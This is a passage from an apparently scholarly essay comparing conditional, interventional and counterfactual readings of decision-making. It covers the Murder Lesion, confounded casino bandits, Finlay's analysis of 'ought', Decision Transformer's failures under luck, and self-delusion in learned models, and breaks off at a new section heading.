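Some defenders of causal decision theory reply that the weights should be fixed only for a moment. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, says that under the theory Mary should act on her current beliefs, and that Egan wrongly ties her to her initial ones. Shooting looks better at first, but when she notices that she is coming to favour it, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. Once she thinks she would probably miss, waiting is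 the better choice under causal decision theory.

She can't stop there, because the more she expects to wait, the less likely it seems that she has the lesion. Gibbard and Harper had described the same instability in the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death will come to the city named in an appointment book, whose author is very good at predicting where the man will be. Whether he expects to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, he has reason to do the other.

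Brian Skyrms modelled this kind of deliberation as a process in which an agent becomes more confident that she will do whatever looks better than her present prospects. Suppose Mary's probability of having the lesion stays at 0.8 given that she shoots and 20/900 given that she waits. The causal figures then vary with how confident she is that she will shoot.

| P(shoots) | P(lesion) | E if she shot | E if she waited |
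|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

If Mary gradually adjusts her confidence that she will shoot, it will settle at about 61%. She then thinks it 50% likely that she has the lesion, so the options tie and she has no reason to keep changing her mind. On the causal readings, shooting therefore promotes E at the start of her deliberation but makes no difference to the probability of E once the options tie. P(E|A) is 0.26 throughout, because it depends on how common the lesion is among people who shoot, not on how likely Mary is to shoot.

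Joyce argues that only the tie should guide Mary's choice. As Armendt reads him, Joyce holds that an agent must use any free information that bears on her decision, and that deliberation keeps giving Mary such information until she reaches the tie. Causal decision theory then allows her to pick either option. Frank Arntzenius also requires a rational agent to be at the tie, but he would have her perform a mixture of the options, giving each a certain probability. Armendt requires neither the tie nor the mixture. Thinking takes time, and someone who has to stop early can rationally do what looks best at that point. He adds that it is hard to work out exactly where the tie lies in most realistic cases, so people who recognise the pattern may as well just pick an option.

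None of these views supports the judgement that waiting is the *only* rational option. Armendt attributes that judgement to stopping deliberation after one step for no good reason, while Joyce suggests that framing and loss aversion may explain it. But even if Mary picks between the tied options, she learns something from her choice. If she shoots, her probability of having the lesion rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and she should expect to have missed. One could object on Egan's behalf that she can foresee this too.

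But waiting has the same defect. If she waits, she becomes almost certain that she doesn't have the lesion and would have hit if she had shot. After shooting, she would think that waiting would have been better by 0.24 (0.5 against 0.26). After waiting, she would think that shooting would have been better by 0.38 (0.88 against 0.5). So if foreseeable regret counts against an option, it counts more heavily against waiting, at least with these numbers. Arntzenius thinks it does count, and that an agent avoids it by being at the tie. Joyce and Armendt accept that Mary may have grounds for regret whatever she does. I therefore think the strongest argument for waiting is the one from conditioning. People who wait succeed about twice as often as people who shoot, but a two-boxer has already rejected an argument of that form.

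### Can one theory get both cases right?

If it is rational to take both boxes and irrational for Mary to shoot, both standard theories are wrong. Pruss (2010), in *causal decision theory and determinism*, treats the two theories as methods of estimating how much better one option is than another, and concludes that the evidential method fails in medical versions of Newcomb's problem and the causal method fails in Egan's cases. According to the blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), Egan's cases show that philosophers had no adequate formal account of the principle "do what's most likely to bring about the best results".

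*Egan and Agents* proposes a modified evidential theory to deal with both kinds of case. The agent tests whether conditioning is misleading by holding fixed a feature that matters to her and correlates with her action, but that her action doesn't influence. In Newcomb's problem the feature is whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes is better either way, so conditioning misleads the player. In Mary's case the feature is whether she has the lesion. Waiting is better if she has it and shooting is better if she doesn't, so the test gives no single answer for conditioning to contradict. That would leave her free to follow conditioning and wait.

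If that is how the test works, a small change in the payoffs can reverse the choice. Suppose someone gives players an extra $1,001 if they take one box and find the million. Taking one box is now $1 better if the box is full, while taking both is still $1,000 better if it is empty. Neither choice is better in both cases, so the player would go back to conditioning and take one box. But a convinced two-boxer seems to have little reason to change her mind for a $1 advantage, since taking both boxes is still about $500 better on average if the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

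Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. Whether a two-boxer should accept this depends on why she takes both boxes. If her reason is only that taking both is better whatever the box contains, she has no matching argument for shooting, because shooting is worse than waiting if Mary has the lesion. But if she thinks people should always act on their current beliefs about what each option would cause, she must also think Mary should shoot as long as Mary believes she probably doesn't have the lesion.

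## The casino that reads its gamblers: using one's own inclination as evidence

If Mary shoots, she learns something about her brain that would have helped her decide, but she learns it too late to use. She would do better if she could notice an inclination to shoot before acting and treat it as evidence. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino in which gamblers would win three times as often if they used their inclinations this way.

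The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Which one a gambler leans towards depends on whether she is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Half of all gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and the two factors are independent. Gamblers don't know that these factors sway them, but the casino does, and it has fitted the machines with sensors that adjust the chance of winning.

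| Gambler | Lights | Leans towards | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

By law, gamblers must be able to win at least 30% of the time. State inspectors pay gamblers to play randomly chosen machines, find that these gamblers win exactly 30% of the time, and approve the casino. Gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time.

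Let the end E be winning, the action A playing M1, and the baseline playing M2. On the casino floor, the people who play M1 are those in the first and last rows, so

P(E|M1) = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

P(E|do(M1)) = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

The figures for M2 are the same. Neither machine promotes winning relative to the other, whether we condition or intervene. Yet in every row the gambler would do better on the machine she doesn't lean towards.

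### The odds on the other machine

What the gambler needs is the probability that she would win on M2, given that she leans towards M1:

P(M2 > E|leans to M1) = (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45

A gambler who leans towards M1 has a 0.45 chance of winning on M2, and one who leans towards M2 has the same chance on M1. P(E|M2) is only 0.15 because it describes people who lean towards M2 and play it. P(E|do(M2)) is 0.30 because it averages over everyone, whatever their inclination. Bareinboim and colleagues recommend choosing the machine with the highest probability of winning given one's inclination, a rule they call the regret decision criterion.

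The formula uses one variable for both the inclination and the act, so it reads as the probability of winning on M2 given that one plays M1. When the two machines in the formula are the same, the Gibbard-Harper lemma applies, and P(M1 > E|M1) equals P(E|M1), which is 0.15. When they differ, one can't estimate the probability by watching gamblers in the casino, because none of them plays against her inclination.

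With only two machines, one can still work it out by combining the floor's results with the inspectors'. Half of all gamblers lean each way, so

P(E|do(M2)) = 0.5 × P(M2 > E|leans to M1) + 0.5 × 0.15

The left side is 0.30, so the unknown probability must be 0.45. With three or more machines, each such equation has several unknowns, so this method no longer works.

In a second version of the casino, gamblers who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, so conditioning favours M1. Randomly assigned gamblers win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2, so intervention favours M2. But gamblers who lean towards M1 would win 60% of the time on M2, and those who lean towards M2 would win 30% of the time on M1. Everyone would therefore do better by switching from the machine they lean towards to the other one, and they would win 45% of the time on average.

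### Recording the inclination, then tossing a coin

An agent can also estimate these probabilities directly. Just before playing, she writes down which machine she was about to choose, then flips a coin to decide which one she plays. After many rounds, she has a win rate for each combination of inclination and machine. Because the coin picks the machine, drunkenness and blinking lights don't affect which one she plays among rounds with the same inclination. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* that this works for any number of machines. The inspectors could have exposed the casino by also recording which machine each gambler had wanted to play.

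Someone who is paying to play wants to win while she learns. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, and Thompson sampling is a common method for solving it. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible win rates for each machine, draws one value at random from each range, and plays the machine with the highest draw. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the algorithm plays the better machine more often.

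Bareinboim and colleagues simulated three versions of the algorithm in both casinos and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. They measured regret, which is how many fewer wins a version gets than a player who knows the hidden factors and always picks the better machine.

| Thompson sampling | Regret, first casino | Regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
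| With the inclination as an extra observation | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal version | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In the first casino, winning 30% of the time instead of 45% means 150 fewer wins in 1,000 rounds, so the ordinary algorithm did no better than a coin toss. More rounds wouldn't help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the algorithm's regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because it can't use the inclination as evidence.

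The causal version started with more data than the one in the middle row. It used the win rates of gamblers on the floor as its estimates for following an inclination, so it only had to learn what happens when a gambler goes against one. It also gave extra weight to whichever machine looked better. In the reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer asks why the rival algorithm didn't get the floor data too, and thought it should do at least as well with that data. If so, the large improvement comes from recording the inclination and the smaller one mainly from having more data.

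### More machines and longer sequences

In the two-machine casino, a gambler only has to do the opposite of what she feels like doing. Forney and colleagues describe a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20% of the time if they follow their inclinations and 40% if they play at random. If they avoided the machine they prefer and picked randomly among the rest, they would win about 47% of the time. The best strategy is to play the next machine along (or the first, for someone who leans towards the fourth), which wins 60% of the time. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, an algorithm that combined its own results with data from the floor and from the inspectors had an average regret of 42.23, compared with 65.04 without the inspectors' data.

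Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of decisions. In their example, a store manager repeatedly decides whether to restock, and hidden factors affect both his intentions and the results. A program that always does the opposite of what he intends earns an average reward of 0.9 per period, while following his intentions earns 0.1. The program also does better than any that uses only the stock level. It can't run the store without the manager, however, because it needs his intentions as input.

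The best policy that uses the inclination is provably never worse than the best one that ignores it, because an agent can always disregard what she has recorded. If no hidden factor affects both the inclination and the outcome, the two policies do equally well. But an agent who uses her inclination may then learn more slowly, because with four machines she has to estimate sixteen win rates instead of four. Another NIPS reviewer worried about this slowdown when the inclination turns out to be irrelevant.

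In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) consider actions that send different versions of the same input to different parts of a system. They require the experimenter to state which of these actions she can carry out, because a counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition even if no available experiment corresponds to it.

### Do we need a third kind of conditional?

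The casino example might seem to show that rational choice requires more than P(E|A) and P(E|do(A)). The formula combines the act the gambler is about to perform with a different act she might perform instead. That makes it a counterfactual, which Pearl ranks above interventions in his hierarchy of causal questions. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that a gambler who knows only the effects of intervening on the whole population can't find the best strategy.

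That conclusion is right, but a simpler explanation is that the population is too broad. A doctor who knows the size of a kidney stone uses the success rates for stones of that size, and a gambler who knows her inclination can do the same:

P(E|do(M2) and leans to M1) = 0.45

This is an ordinary intervention on a group selected by an ordinary observation. In their reply to the reviewers on the NIPS page, Bareinboim and colleagues agree that treating the intention as an observation works, and call this the essence of their proposal. Forney and colleagues likewise call their criterion "equivalently an interventional quantity".

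The similarity reading also gives 0.45, because if a gambler who leans towards M1 played M2 instead, she would be just as drunk and the lights would be the same.

In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues still distinguish an intended action from an ordinary observation. They argue that an intervention leaves an ordinary observation unchanged but replaces an intended action, which therefore exists only when nobody intervenes. This holds only if the model has a single variable for the intention and the act. Their own diagram of the new policy has separate variables for them, so setting the act from outside leaves the intention unchanged. One could try the same with Park and Lee's actions by giving each part of the system its own copy of the input and intervening on the copies separately.

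The counterfactual formula does have one practical advantage. With two machines, an agent can calculate the 0.45 from floor data and a randomised trial even if nobody recorded inclinations. She must assume that the people on the floor did what they were inclined to do, so that their acts can stand in for their inclinations. She must also assume that people who choose M1 freely win as often as they would have if an experimenter had assigned them to it. When she sits down to play, she still needs to know which machine she is inclined to choose.

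Suppose a gambler leans towards M1, plays it and loses. Whether she would have won on M2 is a question that does require a third kind of conditional. As with the patient whose keyhole operation failed, the success rates (here 15% on M1 and 45% on M2) give only a range for the probability that she would have won. If every round won on M1 would also have been won on M2, the probability is 0.30/0.85, or about 35%. If no round would have been won on both machines, it is 0.45/0.85, or about 53%. Recording inclinations can't narrow this range. But she doesn't need the answer to choose a machine, because she chooses before she plays.

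### The gap between inclination and act

Treating the inclination as an observation assumes that it comes before the act and that the agent can still do something else. The agent also has to record it at the right moment. People change their minds as they deliberate, and Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final choice as the intention. That choice can't be one that already takes the rule into account. A gambler who leans towards M1 and has learned to switch will decide on M2. If she counts that decision as her new inclination, she will have to switch back to M1, and then to M2 again. Before she applies the rule, she has to record the inclination that the drink and the lights produced.

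Why she departs from her inclination also matters. Suppose gamblers switch by willpower instead of by a coin toss, and only sober ones manage it. Those who lean towards M1 but play M2 are then all sober and win 50% of the time, whereas everyone who leans towards M1 would average 45% if they all played M2. Conditioning on just the inclination and the act therefore gives the wrong figure for the effect of switching, and only an intervention among people with that inclination gives the right one.

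*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that for an agent who learns by interacting directly with its environment, conditional probabilities are also causal. In the casino, this holds if the gambler's choices depend only on what she has recorded and on chance. An evidential decision theorist who conditions on her inclination, as in the tickle defence, then reaches 0.45 without the do-operator.

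Finally, both sides must assume that a deliberate switch works like one decided by a coin. In this casino it does, because the sensors detect drunkenness, not decisions. Suppose instead that the sensors could detect which machine a gambler had decided to play and lower her chance of winning on it to 15%, but couldn't predict a coin toss. In her coin-toss records, people who lean towards M1 could still win 45% of the time on M2. But if she then decided to play M2, her chance of winning would be only 15%.

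## Agents that plan by assuming success

A gambler can compare slot machines by asking how likely she would be to win on each. She could also suppose that she has won and ask which machine she probably played. Stephen Finlay analyses "ought" as a claim about what someone probably did, given that the end came about, and some computer programs choose their actions by much the same formula.

### "Ought" as a prediction

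Finlay (2009), in *Oughts and Ends*, looks for a single meaning of "ought" that fits both "it ought to rain tomorrow" and "in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd". He takes the first to mean that rain is more likely than no rain, given the circumstances. He reads the second the same way, but "in order to evade arrest" adds Max's escape to the circumstances. The sentence then means that if Max escapes, he is more likely to have mingled with the crowd than to have done anything else open to him. On this account, an agent ought to do A for the sake of E if P(A|E) is higher than P(B|E) for every alternative B.

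"Must" and "may" fit the same pattern. You must have a job to earn money if you have one in every possibility in which you earn money, and you may do something to earn money if you do it in at least one of those possibilities. Evers (2011), in *Weight for Stephen Finlay*, points out that Finlay needs to use the probability of the means given the end to explain why "must" implies "ought" but not the reverse.

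Finlay admits that his analysis "seems to get things the wrong way around". What someone ought to do shouldn't depend on what she is likely to do, but by Bayes' rule P(A|E) depends on exactly that:

P(A|E) = P(E|A) × P(A) / P(E)

Suppose a taxi gets a traveller to the airport on time with probability 0.8, and a bus does so with probability 0.4. If she is equally likely to take either, then

P(taxi|on time) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

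But if she takes the bus nine times in ten,

P(bus|on time) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.82

Under the formula, she now ought to take the bus simply because she usually does. This happens whenever she is more than twice as likely to take the bus as the taxi.

Finlay's solution is to leave her habits out of the circumstances, so that every option starts equally likely. He later called this assumption symmetry of choice. Cariani (2013), in *Epistemic and Deontic Should*, gives a short proof that the assumption makes the two rankings agree. P(A|E) is higher than P(B|E) exactly when P(A and E) is higher than P(B and E). If P(A) equals P(B), dividing both sides of the second inequality by that probability gives P(E|A) > P(E|B). Without the assumption, the two rankings may still agree, but they don't have to.

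### Means that are hard to carry out

Evers (2010), in *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons*, objects that options can differ in probability for reasons unrelated to the agent's habits. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to try for a taxi or a bus, but finds a taxi only one time in ten when she tries. She then takes a taxi 5% of the time and a bus 50% of the time. If she misses her flight whenever she tries for a taxi and fails, P(bus|on time) is 0.2/0.24, or 0.83, although a taxi would still be the better way to travel if she found one.

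In reply, Finlay suggested to Evers that each option should be equally likely to be *performed*, not just attempted. This puts the taxi back at 0.67, but it also means that, if the end is to become very rich, we have to evaluate "you ought to win the lottery" as if winning were as likely as any other way of getting rich. Evers regards this odd consequence as a slight worry. With the true odds the sentence comes out false, and it does sound false, unlike "you ought to *try* to win the lottery".

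It seems better for someone making a choice to list only options she can take at will. Trying for a taxi gets the traveller to the airport on time with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and taking the bus gets her there on time with probability 0.4, so she should take the bus. If she is equally likely to try either, both directions of conditioning also favour the bus.

Cariani rejects symmetry of choice altogether. His example is Sam, a superstitious Barcelona fan who bets against his team only when he sees a rare cloud pattern. The clouds have no connection with the result, and Sam bets only to win money. Suppose the pattern appears before one game in twenty and Barcelona has a 45% chance of winning tonight, with no draws. Then

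P(bets on Barcelona|wins money) = (0.95 × 0.45) / (0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55) = 0.94

Yet Sam should bet against Barcelona. Finlay can get the right answer by assuming that the two bets are equally likely, but anyone who knows Sam has good evidence that they aren't. Cariani also considers the sentence "if it's snowing outside, you should take the train". Even if driving and taking the train start out equally likely, they may not be once we suppose that it is snowing, because snow often makes driving impossible. Cariani agrees that an option's prior probability is irrelevant to whether someone should choose it, but he thinks ignoring these probabilities is very different from stipulating that they are all equal.

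Equal probabilities also don't distinguish a means from a symptom. In the earlier example, the boxer's shoulder dropped at half of the moments, so dropping it and keeping it still were already equally likely. It dropped before every punch that landed, so P(drops shoulder|hit) is 1, and the formula implies that he ought to drop his shoulder in order to land a punch. Finlay considers requiring that the end come about partly because of the means, but decides that he doesn't need to, because ordinary conversation already leads people to expect such a connection, and sentences that lack it are odd rather than false. That may be enough for a theory of what "ought" means, but a planner that relied on the formula would drop its shoulder even though that doesn't help the punch land.

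### Planning as inference

Computer scientists use a family of methods called planning as inference, in which a program has a model of what its actions lead to and gives each possible plan a prior probability. The program then treats the goal as if it had been observed and infers which plans probably led to it. These methods are attractive because they can choose actions using algorithms designed to infer causes from evidence, such as a disease from its symptoms.

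The designer can make all plans equally likely beforehand, which is Finlay's assumption in another form. But it matters whether the program compares whole plans or only first steps. Suppose that going left leads to a locked door and ten keys, and the program knows which key fits. Going right leads to a lottery with ten tickets, each with a 0.3 chance of winning. The program therefore has twenty plans. Only one plan that starts by going left succeeds, but it always does. The ten that start by going right each succeed 30% of the time. Given success, the total probabilities are

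P(left|success) = 1 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 0.25

P(right|success) = 3 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 0.75

The most likely single plan is to go left and use the key that fits. Its probability is 0.25, compared with 0.075 for each lottery ticket. A program that chooses the most likely first step will instead go right, and succeed 30% of the time rather than always. It underrates going left because it treats its later choice of key as random.

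### Copying what came before a high score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn a high total reward, called the return. In the offline version, it learns only from records of earlier behaviour. One approach works from means to end by estimating the average return each action leads to. Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, works from end to means. It trains a neural network to predict the recorded agent's next action from the situation and the return the agent went on to get. To use the network, one enters the return one wants and carries out the action it predicts.

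If the end E is getting that return, the network has learned P(A|E). The prior probability of each action is how often the recorded agent took it, so the priors need not be equal.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how planning by assuming success goes wrong when outcomes are partly random. In their simplest environment, the agent chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and two gambles. One gamble gives 1 half the time and a large loss otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The other never gives exactly 1 and also loses on average. The recorded agent picked each action a third of the time.

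Take 300 recorded episodes and ask for a return of 1. All 100 episodes with the safe action qualify, as do 50 of the 100 with the first gamble. Keeping only these removes the 50 losing gambles, and with them the evidence that gambling is risky. Among the remaining episodes the gamble always pays, and a third of the agents in them gambled. A policy that copies them will also gamble a third of the time, but its gambles will pay only half the time, as usual. Its average return is

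1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

More data would not change this figure, because the proportions would stay the same.

The recorded actions were equally likely, so Finlay's assumption holds, and the safe action is the most likely one given success. The policy does badly because it chooses each action as often as the successful agents did, instead of always choosing the most likely one. But always choosing the most likely action wouldn't help if the recorded agent had strong habits. If it had chosen the gamble nine times as often as the safe action, the gamble would have a probability of 0.82 given a return of 1, the same as the bus.

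Paster and colleagues proved the condition under which such a policy is certain to reach its target. Given the history so far, learning that the recorded agent reached the target must not change the probability of what the environment does next. The gambling example violates this condition, because that information raises the chance that the gamble pays from a half to 1. The condition always holds if nothing is random, because an action sequence that worked once will work again. Most standard tests for these methods were nearly deterministic, which had hidden the problem. The proof assumes unlimited data and a policy that takes the whole history into account. An earlier draft claimed the result for policies that depend only on the current situation, until another group found a counterexample.

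### Averaging out the luck

Paster and colleagues tested three methods on the gambling task and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who was usually optimal, and the other half from one who played only in that column, relying on the opponent's failure to block it. If the first player always won and the second won a fifth of the time, one recorded win in six would be due to luck. The third task was a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The best possible average score is 1 on every task.

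| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-Learning estimates the average return of each action and solves the gambling task. Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's results table lists 0.80, but according to the text it could not average more than 0.2, equivalent to winning about 60% of games. A simpler network trained in the same way scored 0.24. The 2048 result is clearer. Decision Transformer did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

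ESPER is the remedy that Paster and colleagues proposed. It still predicts actions from a return, but it changes which return it uses, in three stages:

- It sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. One network tries to use an episode's cluster to predict what the environment will do next, and the sorting changes to make the cluster useless for that purpose. The cluster must still help to predict the agent's actions, since otherwise the program could put every episode into one cluster.
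- It calculates the average return in each cluster and gives every episode that average in place of its own return.
- It trains a policy to predict actions from the situation and this average.

In the gambling task, a cluster might contain all the episodes with the same action. Lucky and unlucky gambles are then both labelled −2.5, and only the safe action is labelled 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always plays safe. The method still uses the probability of the means given the end, but the end is now a good *average* result, which depends on how the agent behaves and not on luck.

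ESPER's designers acknowledge that it needs a reasonably good model of the environment, that its competing networks can be hard to train, and that different runs may sort the same episodes differently. Its averages also describe the agents whose behavior was recorded. If those agents knew something that the new policy can't observe, as the surgeons knew the size of the stones, averaging out the luck may not remove the confounding.

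### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a different error, which can occur even when a hidden fact is the only source of randomness. One of two boxes, with equal probability, contains a prize, and the other contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Someone trains a model on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

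The model predicts the expert correctly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened box 1, it gives the prize a probability of 1. Suppose we now let the model choose a box by sampling from its own predictions, and it happens to pick box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, then

P(prize|opens box 1) = 1

It would have been equally certain of the prize if it had picked box 2. But its choice was a guess, and an intervention on the choice leaves the prize where it is:

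P(prize|do(opens box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Non-backtracking imaging also gives 0.5, because the closest world in which the model opens the other box has the prize in the same place. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty a self-delusion.

As with the barometer, the records alone don't show the direction of causation. They would look the same if an attendant put the prize into whichever box the player was about to open, and in that case the player really would be certain to win.

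An evidential decision theorist could say that the model should instead condition on "box 1 opened by someone who doesn't know where the prize is", which gives 0.5 without the do-operator. But no such event occurs in the records. Ortega and colleagues recommend a similar approach in practice, treating an action and its intervened version as two different symbols. This resembles Meek and Glymour's proposal to condition on an intervention, and it gives the model much more to learn. Three symbols with two values each have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each value also has an intervened version.

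### Assuming the goal

In the box example, the false certainty doesn't affect the choice, since both boxes look equally good. Ortega and colleagues argue that the same error makes planning by P(A|E) unreliable in general, because an agent that assumes it has reached the goal gets false information about the hidden facts.

An invented example shows how planning by assuming success can lead to the wrong choice. Snow falls on half of all days, and mountain guides know each morning whether it is coming. They take the high pass on fine days and the valley road on snowy ones. Their end is to reach the next village before dark.

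| Weather | Chance of success by the pass | Chance of success by the valley | Guides take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.9 | 0.8 | the pass |
| Snow | 0 | 0.5 | the valley |

The guides use each route half the time, so the priors are equal. They arrive before dark on 90% of the days they take the pass and on 50% of the days they take the valley, so

P(pass|success) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64

A planner that assumes success therefore favours the pass. In effect, it has raised the probability of fine weather from 0.5 to 0.64, although wanting to arrive on time gives no evidence about the weather. For a planner that can't see the forecast, the pass succeeds with probability 0.45 and the valley with probability 0.65. Using equal priors or always taking the most likely action doesn't fix this.

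### Twenty rounds with five levers

Repeated choices can make a self-delusion grow. Ortega and colleagues simulated a machine with five levers. One lever paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knew the best lever pulled it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of the expert then played twenty rounds without being told which lever was best.

Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Lever 3 started with a 0.2 probability of being the best. If the model treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the pull raises this probability to 0.6 and the loss lowers it only to 0.33, so the model ends up more confident in lever 3 than it was at the start. If the model treats its pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to 0.08.

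This can continue indefinitely, because each pull multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen lever over any other by six, while a loss divides them by only three. Even if every pull loses, the odds double with each pull of the same lever. The model settled on a wrong lever in two of the three sample runs in which it conditioned on its own pulls. In all three runs with interventions, it mostly used the best lever by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. The version with interventions is a form of Thompson sampling, the method used in the casino simulations.

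### Text, and learning from recordings

A language model can make the same mistake. It learns from text by writers who knew things it can't observe, such as what they intended or what was on a menu. When it continues from a sentence it generated, it may treat that sentence as evidence about these hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, because the restaurant is serving tacos, but when he asks again, it still says cheeseburgers. The researchers expect the effect to be small when the customer's own words make the hidden facts clear. The mistake doesn't arise if no hidden common cause connects the model's actions with what follows.

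The proposed remedy is a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert will do, picks an action from its own prediction, and carries on from there. The expert then reveals which action he would have taken, and training adjusts the model according to the probability it had given that action, not the one it picked. The model also learns to predict what its own actions lead to. In the box example, it would find the prize only half the time after guessing, so it would learn to predict a 0.5 probability of finding it.

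This requires an expert who is available during training. Recordings are not enough, because the model will sometimes pick box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Using a recording in which the expert opened box 2 brings the error back, since that expert chose box 2 because the prize was there. More recordings would not fix this. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered training such an agent from recordings alone an open problem, and thought that any solution would need assumptions about what the experts had known.

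## What a planner must represent for each reading

An agent that learns only from recordings needs more information, and how much more depends on which reading of "this action makes that end more likely" it uses to choose actions. The table lists the cases in which the readings disagree or one of them breaks down. Each pair of figures gives the probability of the end supposing the action, then its probability supposing the baseline.

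| Case (action / baseline) | Conditioning | Intervention | Similarity without backtracking | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stones (open surgery / keyhole) | Lowers: 0.78, 0.83 | Raises: 0.83, 0.78 | Raises: 0.83, 0.78 | Stone size is a common cause |
| Smoking lesion (not smoking / smoking) | Raises: 0.82, 0.68 | No change: 0.75, 0.75 | No change: 0.75, 0.75 | The act is a symptom of a gene |
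| Newcomb's problem (one box / both) | Raises: 0.99, 0.01 | No change: 0.5, 0.5 | No change: 0.5, 0.5 | The act is evidence of a prediction |
| Three buttons (A / not A) | Raises: 1, 0.5 | Baseline undefined | Raises for the group: 1, 0.9; no change for Debbie: 1, 1 | "Not A" leaves the alternative unspecified |
| Two random buttons (Left / Right) | Raises: 0.7, 0.4 | Raises: 0.7, 0.4 | No change on Lewis's truth conditions: 0, 0 | Chance |
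| Bet on the past (Bet 2 / Bet 1) | Raises: 1, 0 | No change: 0.5, 0.5 | No change with small miracles: 0.5, 0.5; raises with fixed laws: 1, 0 | Determinism |
| Murder Lesion (shooting / waiting) | Lowers: 0.26, 0.5 | Raises: 0.82, 0.5 | Raises: 0.82, 0.5 | The act is evidence of how well it would work |
| Casino, for someone who leans towards M1 (M2 / M1) | Undefined, since nobody on the floor plays M2 | Raises: 0.45, 0.15 | Raises: 0.45, 0.15 | Hidden factors produce the inclination |
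| Mountain guides (pass / valley) | Raises: 0.9, 0.5 | Lowers: 0.45, 0.65 | Lowers: 0.45, 0.65 | The guides know the forecast |

Intervention and similarity agree in most rows, as expected from Huber's proof that intervening is a form of imaging. They differ when the action is indefinite, when the outcome is a matter of chance, or when the past and the laws determine what the agent does. Even when they agree, a planner may need different information to calculate each one.

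### Conditioning: the planner's own acts as events

To condition, a planner needs a joint distribution over variables that include its own acts. This distribution gives a probability to every combination of the variables' values. Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, notes that such a distribution determines how probabilities change after any observation. The distribution alone doesn't determine the effects of an action, because it represents finding the barometer at Fair and setting it to Fair as the same event.

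Engineers often avoid this problem by adding a variable for the act itself, such as "heating the barometer", and conditioning on that. The evidentialist's reply about the barometer has the same form. Pearl objects that someone then has to foresee every act and estimate its effects beforehand. We can't infer what happens if the planner does both A and B from what happens after each alone, so a planner with ten acts it can combine freely may need estimates for 1,024 combinations.

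*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a difficulty that remains even with a complete list of acts. Suppose a deterministic program has an accurate description of itself and its surroundings. It will do exactly one thing, so every other act has probability zero. Conditioning on those other acts is undefined, as it was when Debbie was certain to press A, so the program can't compare them with what it will do.

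Making the program slightly unsure of what it will do removes the zero probabilities, but it can introduce misleading correlations. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best option, cosmic rays have probably damaged it, and it would pay a lot to have someone reset it. The best option looks bad because of the damage that would probably have led the agent to take it.

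### Intervention: a graph and a place to cut it

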